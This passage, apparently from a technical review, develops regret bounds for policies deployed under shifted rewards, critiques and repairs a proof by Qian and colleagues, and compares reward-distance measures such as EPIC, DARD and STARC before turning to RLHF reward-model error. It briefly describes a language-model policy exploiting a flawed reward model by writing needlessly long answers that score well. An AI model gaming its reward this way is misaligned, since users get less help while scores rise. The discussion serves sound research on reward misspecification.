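A policy trained on r, however, depends on the old values as well as the old rewards, and those values can be wrong by φ/(1 − γ). Substituting this for ε gives 2φ/(1 − γ)². With φ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 20, whereas the regret identity gives 2.0. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the value-error bound allows new, unrelated errors at every step. In a reward shift, all the value errors come from the same Δ, and a policy receives each reward change only when it takes the action concerned.

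The direct bound is also easier to use, because anyone who has both reward functions can calculate φ by comparing them. Calculating ε exactly requires knowing the optimal values, though Singh and Yee describe a method from Porteus (1971) that bounds ε by measuring how far the estimate is from satisfying the Bellman equation.

Singh and Yee warn that a small loss of return can mean complete failure. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away and nothing otherwise. At γ = 0.9, the goal is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches it has a regret of only about 0.005. A guarantee that regret stays below 0.01 would be useless for this task.

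### Regret as a sum of single decisions

The identity compares whole policies, while Qian and colleagues' theory adds up losses decision by decision. A standard result, the performance-difference lemma, connects the two approaches. According to *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023), one of the first statements of the lemma is in Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

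The lemma uses the advantage of an action under a policy, which is the expected return from taking that action once and then following the policy, minus the expected return from following the policy from the start. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) states that, for finite episodes, the first policy's expected return minus the second's equals the expected sum of the advantages of the actions the first policy takes during an episode, with each advantage calculated under the second policy.

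If the values belong to an optimal policy, the lemma becomes the rule that added up the courier's regret one delivery at a time. Let V*_h(s) be the optimal value of state s at step h, which equals the highest Q*_h(s, a) over all actions. Then

max J − J(π) = Σ_h E_π[V*_h(s_h) − Q*_h(s_h, a_h)],

where E_π averages over the states and actions that π itself produces. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives this form, and the proof is short. By the Bellman equation, Q*_h(s_h, a_h) equals the reward at step h plus the expected value of V*_{h+1} in the next state. Each term of the sum is therefore, on average,

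V*_h(s_h) − V*_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − (reward at step h).

Summing the steps cancels every value except the first, because each of the others appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves V*_1(s_1) minus the total reward, and the average of this difference is the regret. For discounted returns, *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the lemma by the same cancellation, with each step weighted by γ^t.

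### Rational risk and its bound

Qian and colleagues call an action perfectly rational if it comes from a policy that maximises expected Q* in the current state, among a fixed class of policies such as those a given neural network can represent. Their expected rational value risk is the Q* of the rational action minus the Q* of the action taken, summed over the H steps of a deployment episode. Developers usually can't observe this quantity, so the empirical rational value risk replaces it with an average over the states visited in T training episodes, using the training environment's optimal values.

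The rational risk gap is the absolute difference between these two risks. A small gap means that the loss measured in training is close to the loss in deployment, though both may be large.

Corollary 5 of the paper bounds the gap when the environment and the reward both change. The bound is a sum of six terms, where k is the number of available actions.

| Term | What it allows for |
| --- | --- |
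| 2L_s H · W₁(p₀†, p₀) | Different starting states |
| 2H² L_s(L_p + 1) · W₁(p†, p) | Different transition probabilities |
| 4 Σ_h R̂_h | Fitting chance features of the training states |
| 6H² √(log(4H/δ)/(2T)) | Sampling error from a limited number of episodes |
| 2L_Π H √(2 log k) | Earlier policies having collected the training states |
| H(H + 1)φ | Reward shift |

In the starting-state and transition terms, W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions. L_s bounds how quickly optimal values change between states, and L_p bounds how much a difference in transitions moves the distribution of states at each step.

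R̂_h is the empirical Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of value functions can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the training states. A class that can match them closely can also fit noise, which makes training results less reliable.

The sampling term depends on δ, the allowed probability that the whole bound fails, and shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√T. With ten steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 10. At δ = 0.05, the sampling term falls below 10 only after about 12,000 episodes.

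The policy term doesn't shrink with more updates. It arises because the training states come from every policy the agent used while learning, whereas the deployment states come from the final policy. L_Π measures how strongly expected values depend on this difference. Qian and colleagues start from a policy that chooses all actions equally often and allow each update a KL divergence of at most 4 log k/T². As the number of updates grows, the permitted change in each one shrinks, but the total permitted change stays the same, so the policy term remains in their result for unlimited training.

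One could make this term smaller without further assumptions. The proof bounds the average total variation distance between the final policy and the earlier ones by √(2 log k), which is 1.18 for two actions and rises with more. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so using 1 as the bound would reduce the term to 2L_Π H, which still wouldn't vanish with more training.

### Why the reward-shift term can be linear

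Qian and colleagues derive the bound H(H + 1)φ from how much Q* can change, which is at most (H − h + 1)φ at step h. The loss at each step is a difference between two Q* values, and each can change by up to that amount. Doubling this maximum and summing over all steps gives 2φ(H + … + 2 + 1) = H(H + 1)φ. The paper swaps the symbols for the two rewards between its assumption and its corollary, but this doesn't affect the result because the limit on their difference is symmetric.

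One step in the printed proof fails in general. It compares the optimal values of the next state under r and r′ by averaging both sets of Q* values over the actions of a single optimal policy π*, but the two rewards may have different optimal policies. At the courier's last delivery, the optimal value is 0.55 under r and 0.60 under r′, a rise of 0.05. Averaging both over the policy that takes road A gives 0.55 and 0.45, a fall of 0.10.

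Comparing the two maxima directly repairs the proof. The maximum changes by no more than the largest change in the values being compared, even if a different action now attains it. Replacing the faulty equation with this inequality gives the same bound at each step, and the rest of the induction is unaffected. The inequality also covers the change of rational action in the final comparison, so Corollary 5 holds with its constants unchanged.

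In the courier example, though, its reward-shift term is 10 × 11 × 0.1 = 11, more than the largest possible return of 10. With unlimited training data, only this term remains, because the environment doesn't change and L_Π is zero when there is a single state. The actual gap is 1.50, because the trained courier's risk is zero in training and 1.50 in deployment.

A linear term suffices, by the following derivation, which is new and does not appear in Qian and colleagues' paper.

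1. Suppose that the policy class contains the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q* in every state. The perfectly rational action then attains V*, and by the performance-difference lemma the expected rational value risk equals the regret.
2. Keep the deployment dynamics fixed and calculate this risk under both rewards. Under r′ it is the deployment regret. Under r it is the regret that the same policy would have in the deployment environment if the reward had stayed the same.
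3. By the linear bound, these two regrets differ by at most 2Hφ.
4. The remaining difference, between the deployment risk under r and the empirical risk in training, involves only one reward function. The original theorem for changed environments already covers it.

Adding the two limits replaces H(H + 1)φ with 2Hφ and leaves the other five terms unchanged. The courier's bound falls from 11 to 2.0. In general, the new term is smaller by a factor of (H + 1)/2, which is 50.5 for a hundred steps. With one step, the two terms are equal.

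The quadratic term is too large because it counts the same reward change repeatedly. It allows a loss of 2.0 at the first delivery, since each road's value could change by 1.0 over the ten deliveries ahead. It then allows another 1.8 at the second delivery for the nine that remain, and so on down to 0.2. But the courier can lose at most 2.0 over the whole episode, so if the first choice lost that much, later choices couldn't add to the loss. The limit at each step may be correct, but the losses can't reach all of these limits in the same episode.

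The condition on the policy class matters because a network too small to represent the greedy policy might choose well in one state only by choosing badly in another. The rational action could then come from a different policy in each state, so the risk need not equal the regret of any single policy relative to another.

### Experiments that changed the dynamics

Qian and colleagues tested their theory on two small grid worlds. In Taxi-v3, which has 500 states, a taxi collects a passenger and drives to one of four landmarks. In Cliff Walking, which has 48 states, the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, and each step off the cliff carries a penalty of 100. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict Q*, for 5,000 episodes and averaged all results over five random seeds.

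During training, the environment replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one at a fixed rate of 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. In deployment it always carried out the chosen action. Both worlds are small enough that the researchers could calculate the optimal values exactly and measure the rational risk gap instead of estimating it. In both worlds, the gap rose with the rate of random actions, as the theory predicts for changes in the dynamics.

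At a rate of 10%, they also tested ways of reducing the gap. Domain randomisation, which varies the environment during training, narrowed the gap in both worlds and had the largest effect in Cliff Walking. The most detailed figures are for ℓ2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights that should limit the complexity of the value functions.

| Strength of ℓ2 penalty | Gap in Taxi-v3 | Gap in Cliff Walking |
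| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.34 ± 22.91 | 206.67 ± 26.50 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.07 ± 5.71 | 150.13 ± 18.08 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 17.24 ± 5.66 | 204.48 ± 24.52 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26.95 ± 25.04 | 167.81 ± 12.83 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.31 ± 6.79 | 206.66 ± 46.32 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.16 ± 5.55 | 162.72 ± 16.84 |

The strongest penalty reduced the average gap by 57% in Taxi-v3 and 27% in Cliff Walking. In Cliff Walking, a penalty of 10⁻⁴ lowered the gap by only 1% and a penalty of 10⁻⁶ lowered it by 0.01, while the weakest penalty worked better than either. Qian and colleagues nevertheless describe the benefit as consistent across both worlds. If the benefit came from limiting complexity, it would probably grow more steadily with the strength of the penalty. With five runs per setting and such wide spreads, chance could account for much of this pattern.

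The gap was also a poor proxy for performance. In Cliff Walking, the 10⁻⁶ penalty improved the average reward from −96.34 to −41.84 while the gap stayed the same. Across the settings, the correlation between gap and reward ranged from −0.32 to −0.56. The paper calls these correlations strong, though many researchers would call them moderate.

A supplementary experiment weighted the losses by the states that an optimal policy would visit. The researchers report that early in training, the Cliff Walking agents fell off the cliff so quickly that episodes were short and the gap was small. The gap grew once the agents learned to avoid the cliff without reaching the goal, and shrank when they began to reach it. The researchers also describe a negative correlation between this version of the gap and the size of the environment shift, but call the results consistent with the main experiment, where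 the correlation was positive. This may be a wording error.

None of these experiments deliberately changed the reward function, so the reward-shift term remains untested. Rewards did change indirectly, because training averaged the rewards of random moves into the expected reward for each chosen action. On a square with the cliff on one side, an ordinary move has a reward of −1, but the expected reward for choosing a safe move is −3.5 with 10% random actions and −18.3 with 70%. The transitions changed at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated in these results.

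A direct test would be easy in these worlds. Researchers could keep the transitions fixed, change the penalty for falling or the cost of a step, and calculate the frozen policy's regret exactly. The proof guarantees that the increase in regret can't exceed 2Hφ, and the experiment would show how far below that limit the increase is on ordinary tasks.

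## Which reward differences matter, and how to measure them

The bound 2Hφ covers the worst shift of a given size, and most shifts do much less harm. If deployment pays the courier ten times as much on both roads, φ is 4.95 but road A is still the best choice. Conversely, suppose road A earned 0.501 per delivery in training and road B earned 0.500, and deployment swaps the two. Then φ is only 0.001, but a courier who keeps to road A earns as little as any courier could.

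The swap causes a deployment regret of only 0.01 over ten deliveries, but 0.01 is also the whole difference in return between the best and worst policies. Relative regret divides deployment regret by max J_r′ − min J_r′, the range of returns that policies can achieve, so it is 100% for the swap and zero for the tenfold raise. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case in which the reward functions εr and −εr, for a tiny number ε, are almost equal but rank all policies in opposite orders.

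### Changes that keep the ranking of policies

Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return by the same number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Potential-based shaping also preserves the ranking, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Designers use it to speed up learning when the original reward is rare. They choose a potential u(s) (Φ(s) in most papers) to indicate roughly how promising each state is, then add γu(s′) − u(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The shaped reward depends on the next state, so it takes the form r(s, a, s′), and r(s, a) is its average over next states.

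The proof adds up the extra rewards over T steps:

Σ γ^t [γu(s_{t+1}) − u(s_t)] = γ^T u(s_T) − u(s_0).

Every potential in between cancels, because one step adds it and the next subtracts it. *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on chip design, uses this argument for episodes of finite length. In an endless process with bounded potentials, γ^T u(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving only −u(s_0), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves every policy's regret unchanged.

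Suppose a driver at a depot can go straight home for a reward of 5, or go to a bridge for a reward of 0 and then home for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the direct route returns 5 and the bridge route returns 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose the bridge has a potential of 100 and the other two states have a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
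| Depot to home | 5 | 5 |
| Depot to bridge | 0 | 90 |
| Bridge to home | 10 | −90 |

The bridge route still returns 90 − 0.9 × 90 = 9. The regret is zero, although φ is 100 and the worst-case bound 2φ/(1 − γ) is 2,000. The action-gap test also fails, because it requires a gap above 2,000 at the depot, where the gap is 4 both before and after shaping.

If episodes end, the potential of every terminal state must be zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Grześ (2017). Suppose home also has a potential of 100 and rewards stop on arrival. The direct route then returns 5 + 90 = 95 and the bridge route only 90, so the best route changes. If the process instead continued at home, each further step would add a reward of 90 − 100 = −10, which would bring the two returns back to 5 and 9.

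Other bonuses don't have this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action is best. In an undiscounted task, shaping can't reward a loop like the CoastRunners boat's, because the shaping rewards from leaving a state and returning to it sum to u(s) − u(s) = 0.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* restates. If an added reward isn't potential-based, there is some original reward function and some environment for which none of the old optimal policies remains optimal. The addition may still be harmless in a particular environment.

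One such addition moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call this S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). Suppose half of all deliveries arrive on time, whichever road the courier takes. In training, road A earns 0.55 and road B earns 0.50 regardless of arrival time. In deployment, road A earns 1.55 for arriving on time and −0.45 for arriving late. The average for road A is still 0.55, so every policy's return is unchanged. Comparing averages therefore gives φ = 0, even though road A's reward differs by 1 for each outcome. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for an impossible transition, because that reward never enters the average.

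*STARC* cites a 2023 proof by Skalse and Abate that, for fixed dynamics, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Many more changes keep the same optimal policies but reorder worse ones. In the invariance paper, Skalse and colleagues describe all changes that preserve the optimal policies using a function Ψ(s), the optimal value of each state under the new reward. The average of r′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) over next states must equal Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before, and must be lower for every other action. A fully optimal policy stays optimal after such a change, but an imperfect policy can fall much further short of the optimum.

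### Scaling under an entropy or KL penalty

A policy trained with an entropy bonus chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q_α/α). Shaping subtracts the same u(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the term cancels when the probabilities are normalised and the policy stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this invariance.

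Multiplying all rewards by c doesn't cancel out, because it has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature α by c. At α = 0.05, the courier takes road A 73.1% of the time. With ten times the pay on both roads, that share rises to 99.995%, and with a tenth of the pay it falls to 52.5%. A KL penalty works the same way, so doubling a reward model's scores is equivalent to halving the penalty weight.

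The distances below ignore scale, so training with such a penalty can give different policies under two rewards at distance zero. The policies will be the same if the designer scales the penalty weight by the same factor as the reward.

### EPIC removes shaping and scale

The most direct way to compare two reward functions is to train a policy on one and score it with the other. But training takes a lot of compute, and a poor score may come from failed training rather than from the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proposes Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares reward functions without training a policy. The calculation has four steps.

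1. Choose a coverage distribution, which determines how often each transition (s, a, s′) counts in the comparison.
2. For each state x, calculate m(x), the average reward for leaving x with a randomly drawn action and an independently drawn next state. Let M be the average of m(x) over states.
3. Replace each reward with C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.
4. Calculate the correlation ρ between C(r) and C(r′) over the coverage distribution. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

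Shaping by a potential u adds γu(s′) − u(s) to the reward and γU − u(x) to m(x), where U is the average potential. In step 3, the changes to m exactly cancel the term added to the reward. Positive scaling and constant shifts do not change the correlation. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones.

For the courier, who has only one state, C(r) is each road's pay minus the average pay. With two roads the distance could only be 0 or 1, so we add a road C. If pay changes from (0.55, 0.50, 0.30) to (0.45, 0.60, 0.30), the average is 0.45 both times, and subtracting it gives (0.10, 0.05, −0.15) and (0, 0.15, −0.15). Their correlation is 0.76, so the distance is √(0.244/2) = 0.35. The table compares this shift with three others, weighting the roads equally.

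| Training pay on A, B, C | Deployment pay on A, B, C | φ | EPIC distance | Relative regret of always taking A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 0.55, 0.50, 0.30 | 5.50, 5.00, 3.00 | 4.95 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.451, 0.450, 0.449 | 0.449, 0.450, 0.451 | 0.002 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.55, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0% |

In the last row, the EPIC distance is large even though the trained courier loses nothing, because EPIC compares all the rewards, not just which action is best. A courier who has learned to avoid road C but not yet to prefer A over B could lose heavily from the same shift.

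EPIC comes with a regret bound for finite state and action spaces. If the trained policy is optimal for r, then

deployment regret ≤ 16K · ‖r′‖₂ · (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ),

where ‖r′‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions that matter. At every time step, K times the coverage probability of a transition must be at least the probability that the optimal policy for r, or the one for r′, makes that transition.

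The regret approaches zero as the distance does, but the numerical bound is rarely useful because its multiplier is so large. K is at least 1, so at γ = 0.99 the multiplier is at least 1,600 times the size of the rewards. With nine states and four actions, uniform coverage guarantees only that K is at most 9² × 4 = 324, so the multiplier could be as large as 518,400 times the size of the rewards.

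### DARD avoids impossible transitions

EPIC draws next states independently of the current state and action, so it uses rewards for transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function's value for such a transition is arbitrary because its training data contain nothing similar.

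Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the correlation step but changes the averages. In m(x), the next state comes from a model of the environment's dynamics. In place of M, DARD uses the average reward for moving from a likely successor of s to a likely successor of s′. Shaping still doesn't affect the result. Some of the moves in the second average may be impossible, but they are usually closer to real ones than those in EPIC. The method assumes that the dynamics stay similar in deployment, and Wulfe and colleagues don't prove a regret bound.

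### STARC bounds regret from both sides

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that also removes redistribution. Each distance converts a reward function to a standard form that is the same for all rewards differing only by shaping and redistribution. It then divides the result by its size, unless it is zero everywhere, and measures how far apart the two results are. One standard form is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

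c(r)(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)],

where V is the value function of any fixed policy under r and E averages over next states. This is the advantage of action a under that policy. In the depot example, take a policy that chooses its route by a coin toss. Under the original rewards the depot is worth 7 and the bridge 10, so the advantages are −2 for going straight home, 2 for going to the bridge and 0 for crossing it. Under the shaped rewards the bridge is worth −90, but the advantages are the same, so the distance is zero.

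STARC's upper bound applies to any two policies. If r ranks policy π at least as high as policy π₀, then

J_r′(π₀) − J_r′(π) ≤ U · (max J_r′ − min J_r′) · d(r, r′),

where d is the distance and U is a constant that may depend on the environment. Choosing the best policy for r′ as π₀ and the trained optimal policy as π limits the relative regret to U · d. Skalse and colleagues call a distance with this property sound.

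They show that EPIC is unsound in every environment. Its bound depends on the size of the rewards, and rewards can be huge even when policies differ little in return. In the earlier case, half of all deliveries arrive on time. Suppose each delivery also earns a bonus of 100 if it is on time and a penalty of 100 if it is late, so that these average out. The ordinary pay is 0.55 on road A and 0.50 on road B in training, and the reverse in deployment. The bonuses and penalties dominate the correlation between the two rewards, so the EPIC distance is only 0.00025. But a courier who always takes road A has a relative regret of 100% in deployment. VAL averages out the bonuses and penalties, which leaves two exactly opposite rewards.

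STARC distances also give a lower bound, with another constant L. For any r and r′, there are policies π₀ and π such that r ranks π at least as high as π₀, but switching from π₀ to π loses at least L · d of the achievable range under r′. Without a lower bound, the distance can be large even when no such switch loses much. This happens with EPIC and DARD. Redistributing the pay on road A left every return unchanged, and every STARC distance is zero, but the EPIC and DARD distances are both 0.69 if roads and arrival times have equal weight.

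Skalse and colleagues also give a three-state environment in which DARD is positive for two rewards that agree on every possible transition. Their example includes impossible transitions in the final correlation. Wulfe and colleagues sample the transitions for that correlation from the environment, which would leave only zero rewards to compare here. The example with redistributed reward avoids this problem because both of its outcomes occur.

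A large STARC distance still doesn't imply that the trained policy does badly. In the last row of the courier table, the policies in the lower bound could be "always C" and "always B". Moving from C to B improves the return under the training pay but loses 80% of the achievable range under the deployment pay. But the courier who always takes road A has no regret. The lower bound matters most when training may stop early or settle on an imperfect policy.

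Both bounds also have a geometric explanation. Return is a sum of visit counts times rewards, so a reward function defines a direction in the space of achievable visit counts along which return rises fastest. STARC distances grow with the angle between the directions for r and r′. Improving one return usually improves the other when the angle is small, but some improvements under r must be losses under r′ when it is large. Any two distances with both bounds agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that STARC is essentially a complete answer to how to measure reward differences, though constant factors can still make one distance much more useful than another.

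### How well the distances predict regret

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* tested EPIC on a simulated task in which an agent steers around a wall to reach a goal. It fitted one reward to numerical labels, one to preferences between trajectories, and two to expert demonstrations, using two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It also included Mirage, a reward designed to make the distances give misleading results. Policies trained on each reward earned the following average returns under the true reward, first in the original maze and then with the wall moved.

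| Training reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to labels | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separated the good learned rewards from the bad ones in both mazes. But it placed Mirage closer to the true reward than any learned reward, even though training on Mirage produced one of the worst policies. Mirage matches the true reward except that it gives more reward near one distant spot than at the goal. These distances were computed on transitions from random movement, which rarely reaches that spot. When the coverage distribution also included expert behaviour, Mirage's distance rose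 to 0.397.

Wulfe and colleagues found that EPIC misranked two learned rewards, neither of which was designed to cause the error. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, a policy trained on a reward fitted to numerical labels had an average return of 82.3, while one trained on a reward fitted to preferences had an average return of 32.8. EPIC placed the preference reward closer to the true one, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 against 0.050, but this small difference does not reflect how much worse the second policy was. EPIC also gave a distance of 0.529 to a reward that trained a policy as good as the true reward did. That reward differed from a shaped version of the true one only by random noise on impossible transitions. DARD is less reliable when all nearby transitions earn almost the same reward, because small errors in a reward model can then dominate the result.

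*STARC* reports the largest comparison. Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, measured the regret between optimal policies for 49,152 pairs of rewards, and correlated each distance with that regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the VAL version of STARC, which correspond to 61%, 61% and 73% of the variation in regret. The correlations also depended on how size and distance were measured. Using sums of absolute differences instead of squared ones raised VAL's correlation to 0.873, while one unsuitable combination lowered the correlation for EPIC's standard form to 0.052. Random environments with random rewards may not resemble the revisions designers make in practice.

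Estimates from samples can also be far off in larger environments. In Reacher, the VAL distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it should have been zero, but the estimate was 0.90, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order is right, but the estimates are too noisy to use in the regret bound.

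Missing data causes similar problems for EPIC, as Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. They applied 1,000 random shapings to a constant reward with eight states and calculated EPIC's standard form for one transition. The result should always be zero. With every transition in the sample, the standard deviation of the results was 0, but it rose to 2.84 with about 33% of transitions missing and to 7.36 with about 77% missing. Their distance, SRRD, uses extra averages to cancel more of the leftover shaping.

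Nyanhongo and colleagues tested whether the distances could identify which agent a reward function came from. They did not test whether the distances predict regret. Across 28 combinations of environment and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. On gridworld rewards with deliberate shaping, SRRD was 75.8% accurate, EPIC 69.3% and DARD 70.0%. They left out STARC because it needs value functions, which they argue can take about as much computation as training a policy. Skalse and colleagues say STARC takes little computation, since VAL needs the values of only one fixed policy, such as random movement.

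All these methods need both reward functions. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that include the true reward. A developer who has revised a numerical reward function has both versions, but one who uses a proxy often can't write down the intended reward.

### Rewards that agree only under the training dynamics

Redistribution is harmless only while the outcome probabilities stay the same. Suppose road A's on-time rate falls from 50% to 40%. Under the redistributed pay, road A now earns an average of 0.4 × 1.55 − 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.35, while road B still earns 0.50. A courier trained on fixed pay of 0.55 for road A and 0.50 for road B keeps taking road A, and over ten deliveries earns on average 1.50 less than on road B, though it would have had no regret at the original on-time rate.

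Theorem 4.2 of the invariance paper generalises this example. For any training reward and any two sets of dynamics, there is a second reward function with the same averages under the training dynamics. For every state and action where the dynamics differ, its averages under the deployment dynamics can take any values. This is possible because, when two probability distributions over next states differ, rewards can be chosen to set the average under each one separately. Data that determine a reward function only up to redistribution, even a complete record of the optimal action values, therefore can't guarantee good behaviour once the dynamics change.

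The theorem allows rewards of any size. If the rewards for one action differ by at most B between next states, and the deployment dynamics move a share d of the probability, the action's average reward can change by at most B · d. For road A, B is 2 and d is 0.1, so the limit is 0.2, which equals the fall from 0.55 to 0.35. A small change in dynamics can have a large effect only if the rewards differ greatly between outcomes. The theorem doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the state and action, because the action's average reward is then the same under any dynamics.

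This result is consistent with *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, which claims that EPIC bounds regret even under different dynamics. EPIC ignores only shaping and positive scaling, which are harmless under all dynamics. It doesn't treat redistributed rewards as equivalent, so it places the two versions of the courier's pay 0.69 apart, and at that distance its bound doesn't guarantee a small loss. STARC also ignores redistribution, so its distance of zero was correct for the training environment but wrong for the new one.

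EPIC thus gives false alarms because its guarantee carries over to other environments. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* argues that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. Its example is an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so all policies have the same return if the reward depends only on states. The paper omits this condition, but it is needed, because the courier's next state never depends on the road and the returns still differ. STARC can give a lower bound because its distance changes with the environment's dynamics.

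The paper uses a 3 × 3 grid with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, to show how EPIC distance can warn of a difference that affects the optimal policy only in some environments. Both have the same optimal policy if every move works as intended, but if the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policy for Cliff takes a longer route to avoid the penalty for falling. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 in either case.

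EPIC's guarantee still requires the coverage distribution to include the transitions that become common in deployment. If that distribution gives any of them zero probability, no finite K exists and the bound doesn't apply. A hand-written reward function can supply values for transitions that never occurred in training, but a learned model's values for them may be unreliable. If the deployment dynamics are known or can be sampled, Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating STARC with those dynamics instead of the training ones. For the courier at a 40% on-time rate, this raises the distance between the two versions of the pay from zero to its maximum.

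## Reward error outside the training data

Developers who learn a reward from human judgements have judgements for only a sample of cases. They can estimate the average error on that sample, but not the shift size φ. Below, r is the learned reward, r′ is the intended reward, and the reward error is r − r′.

### How training moves a policy away from the data

Language models' reward functions are usually learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer whose reward is higher by d is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), or 73% when d = 1. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the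 scores would fit the data equally well if the same number were added to all of them. RLHF then trains the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

This training changes which answers the reward model has to judge:

1. The starting model writes the answers that annotators compare. Common kinds of answer therefore appear in many comparisons and rare kinds in few.
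2. The reward model fits the common kinds closely. For rare kinds it has to extrapolate, so its scores may be far too high or too low.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Among equally good answers, those with inflated scores gain the most.
4. The policy now often writes answers that were rare in the data. The reward model is the same as before, but its average error over the policy's answers has grown.

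*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the resulting loss of accuracy the reward-model generalisation gap. In its example, annotators tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model may learn to score length itself. The policy can then produce needlessly long answers that score well but help the user less.

More comparisons of the starting model's answers may not solve the problem, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A reward model generally can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the parameters that fit best on the starting model's answers. Once the policy has changed, different parameters would usually fit better.

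Suppose the true quality of an answer x hundred words long is 2x − x², which peaks at 100 words and falls to zero at 200. The reward model can represent only straight lines, and its training data is spread evenly over lengths from 0 to 100 words. The least-squares fit is x + 1/6, with a root-mean-square error of just 0.07 on that range. At 200 words, where the true quality is zero, the line gives a score of 2.17. Unlimited data from the same range would give the same line. If the model could represent curves and the data included answers of every length, more data would eventually correct the error.

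Ackermann and colleagues instead refit the reward model with importance weights. They weight each comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the starting model to write that pair of answers. This needs no new labels, and they report significantly better policies than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting adds no comparisons in the policy's new style. If that style makes up 1% of the starting model's answers, only about 1 in 10,000 comparisons has it on both sides, so 100,000 comparisons provide about ten useful ones.

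### The coverage bound

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between a policy's value under the learned reward and its value under the true reward. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an episode is a single answer y to a prompt x. This pair has probability p_data(x, y) in the reward model's training data and p_π(x, y) in deployment under policy π. If the objective J includes a KL penalty, the penalty is the same under both rewards and cancels, so J_r(π) − J_r′(π) is the policy's average reward error.

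1. Let w = p_π/p_data, the factor by which the policy makes a pair more common than it was in the data. Averaging the error over the policy's answers is the same as averaging w · (r − r′) over the data.
2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the root-mean-square of one factor times the root-mean-square of the other.
3. The average of w over the data is 1, so the average of w² is 1 plus the average of (w − 1)². That last average is the chi-squared divergence, χ².

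Together these give

|J_r(π) − J_r′(π)| ≤ C(π) · (root-mean-square reward error on the data), where C(π) = √(1 + χ²).

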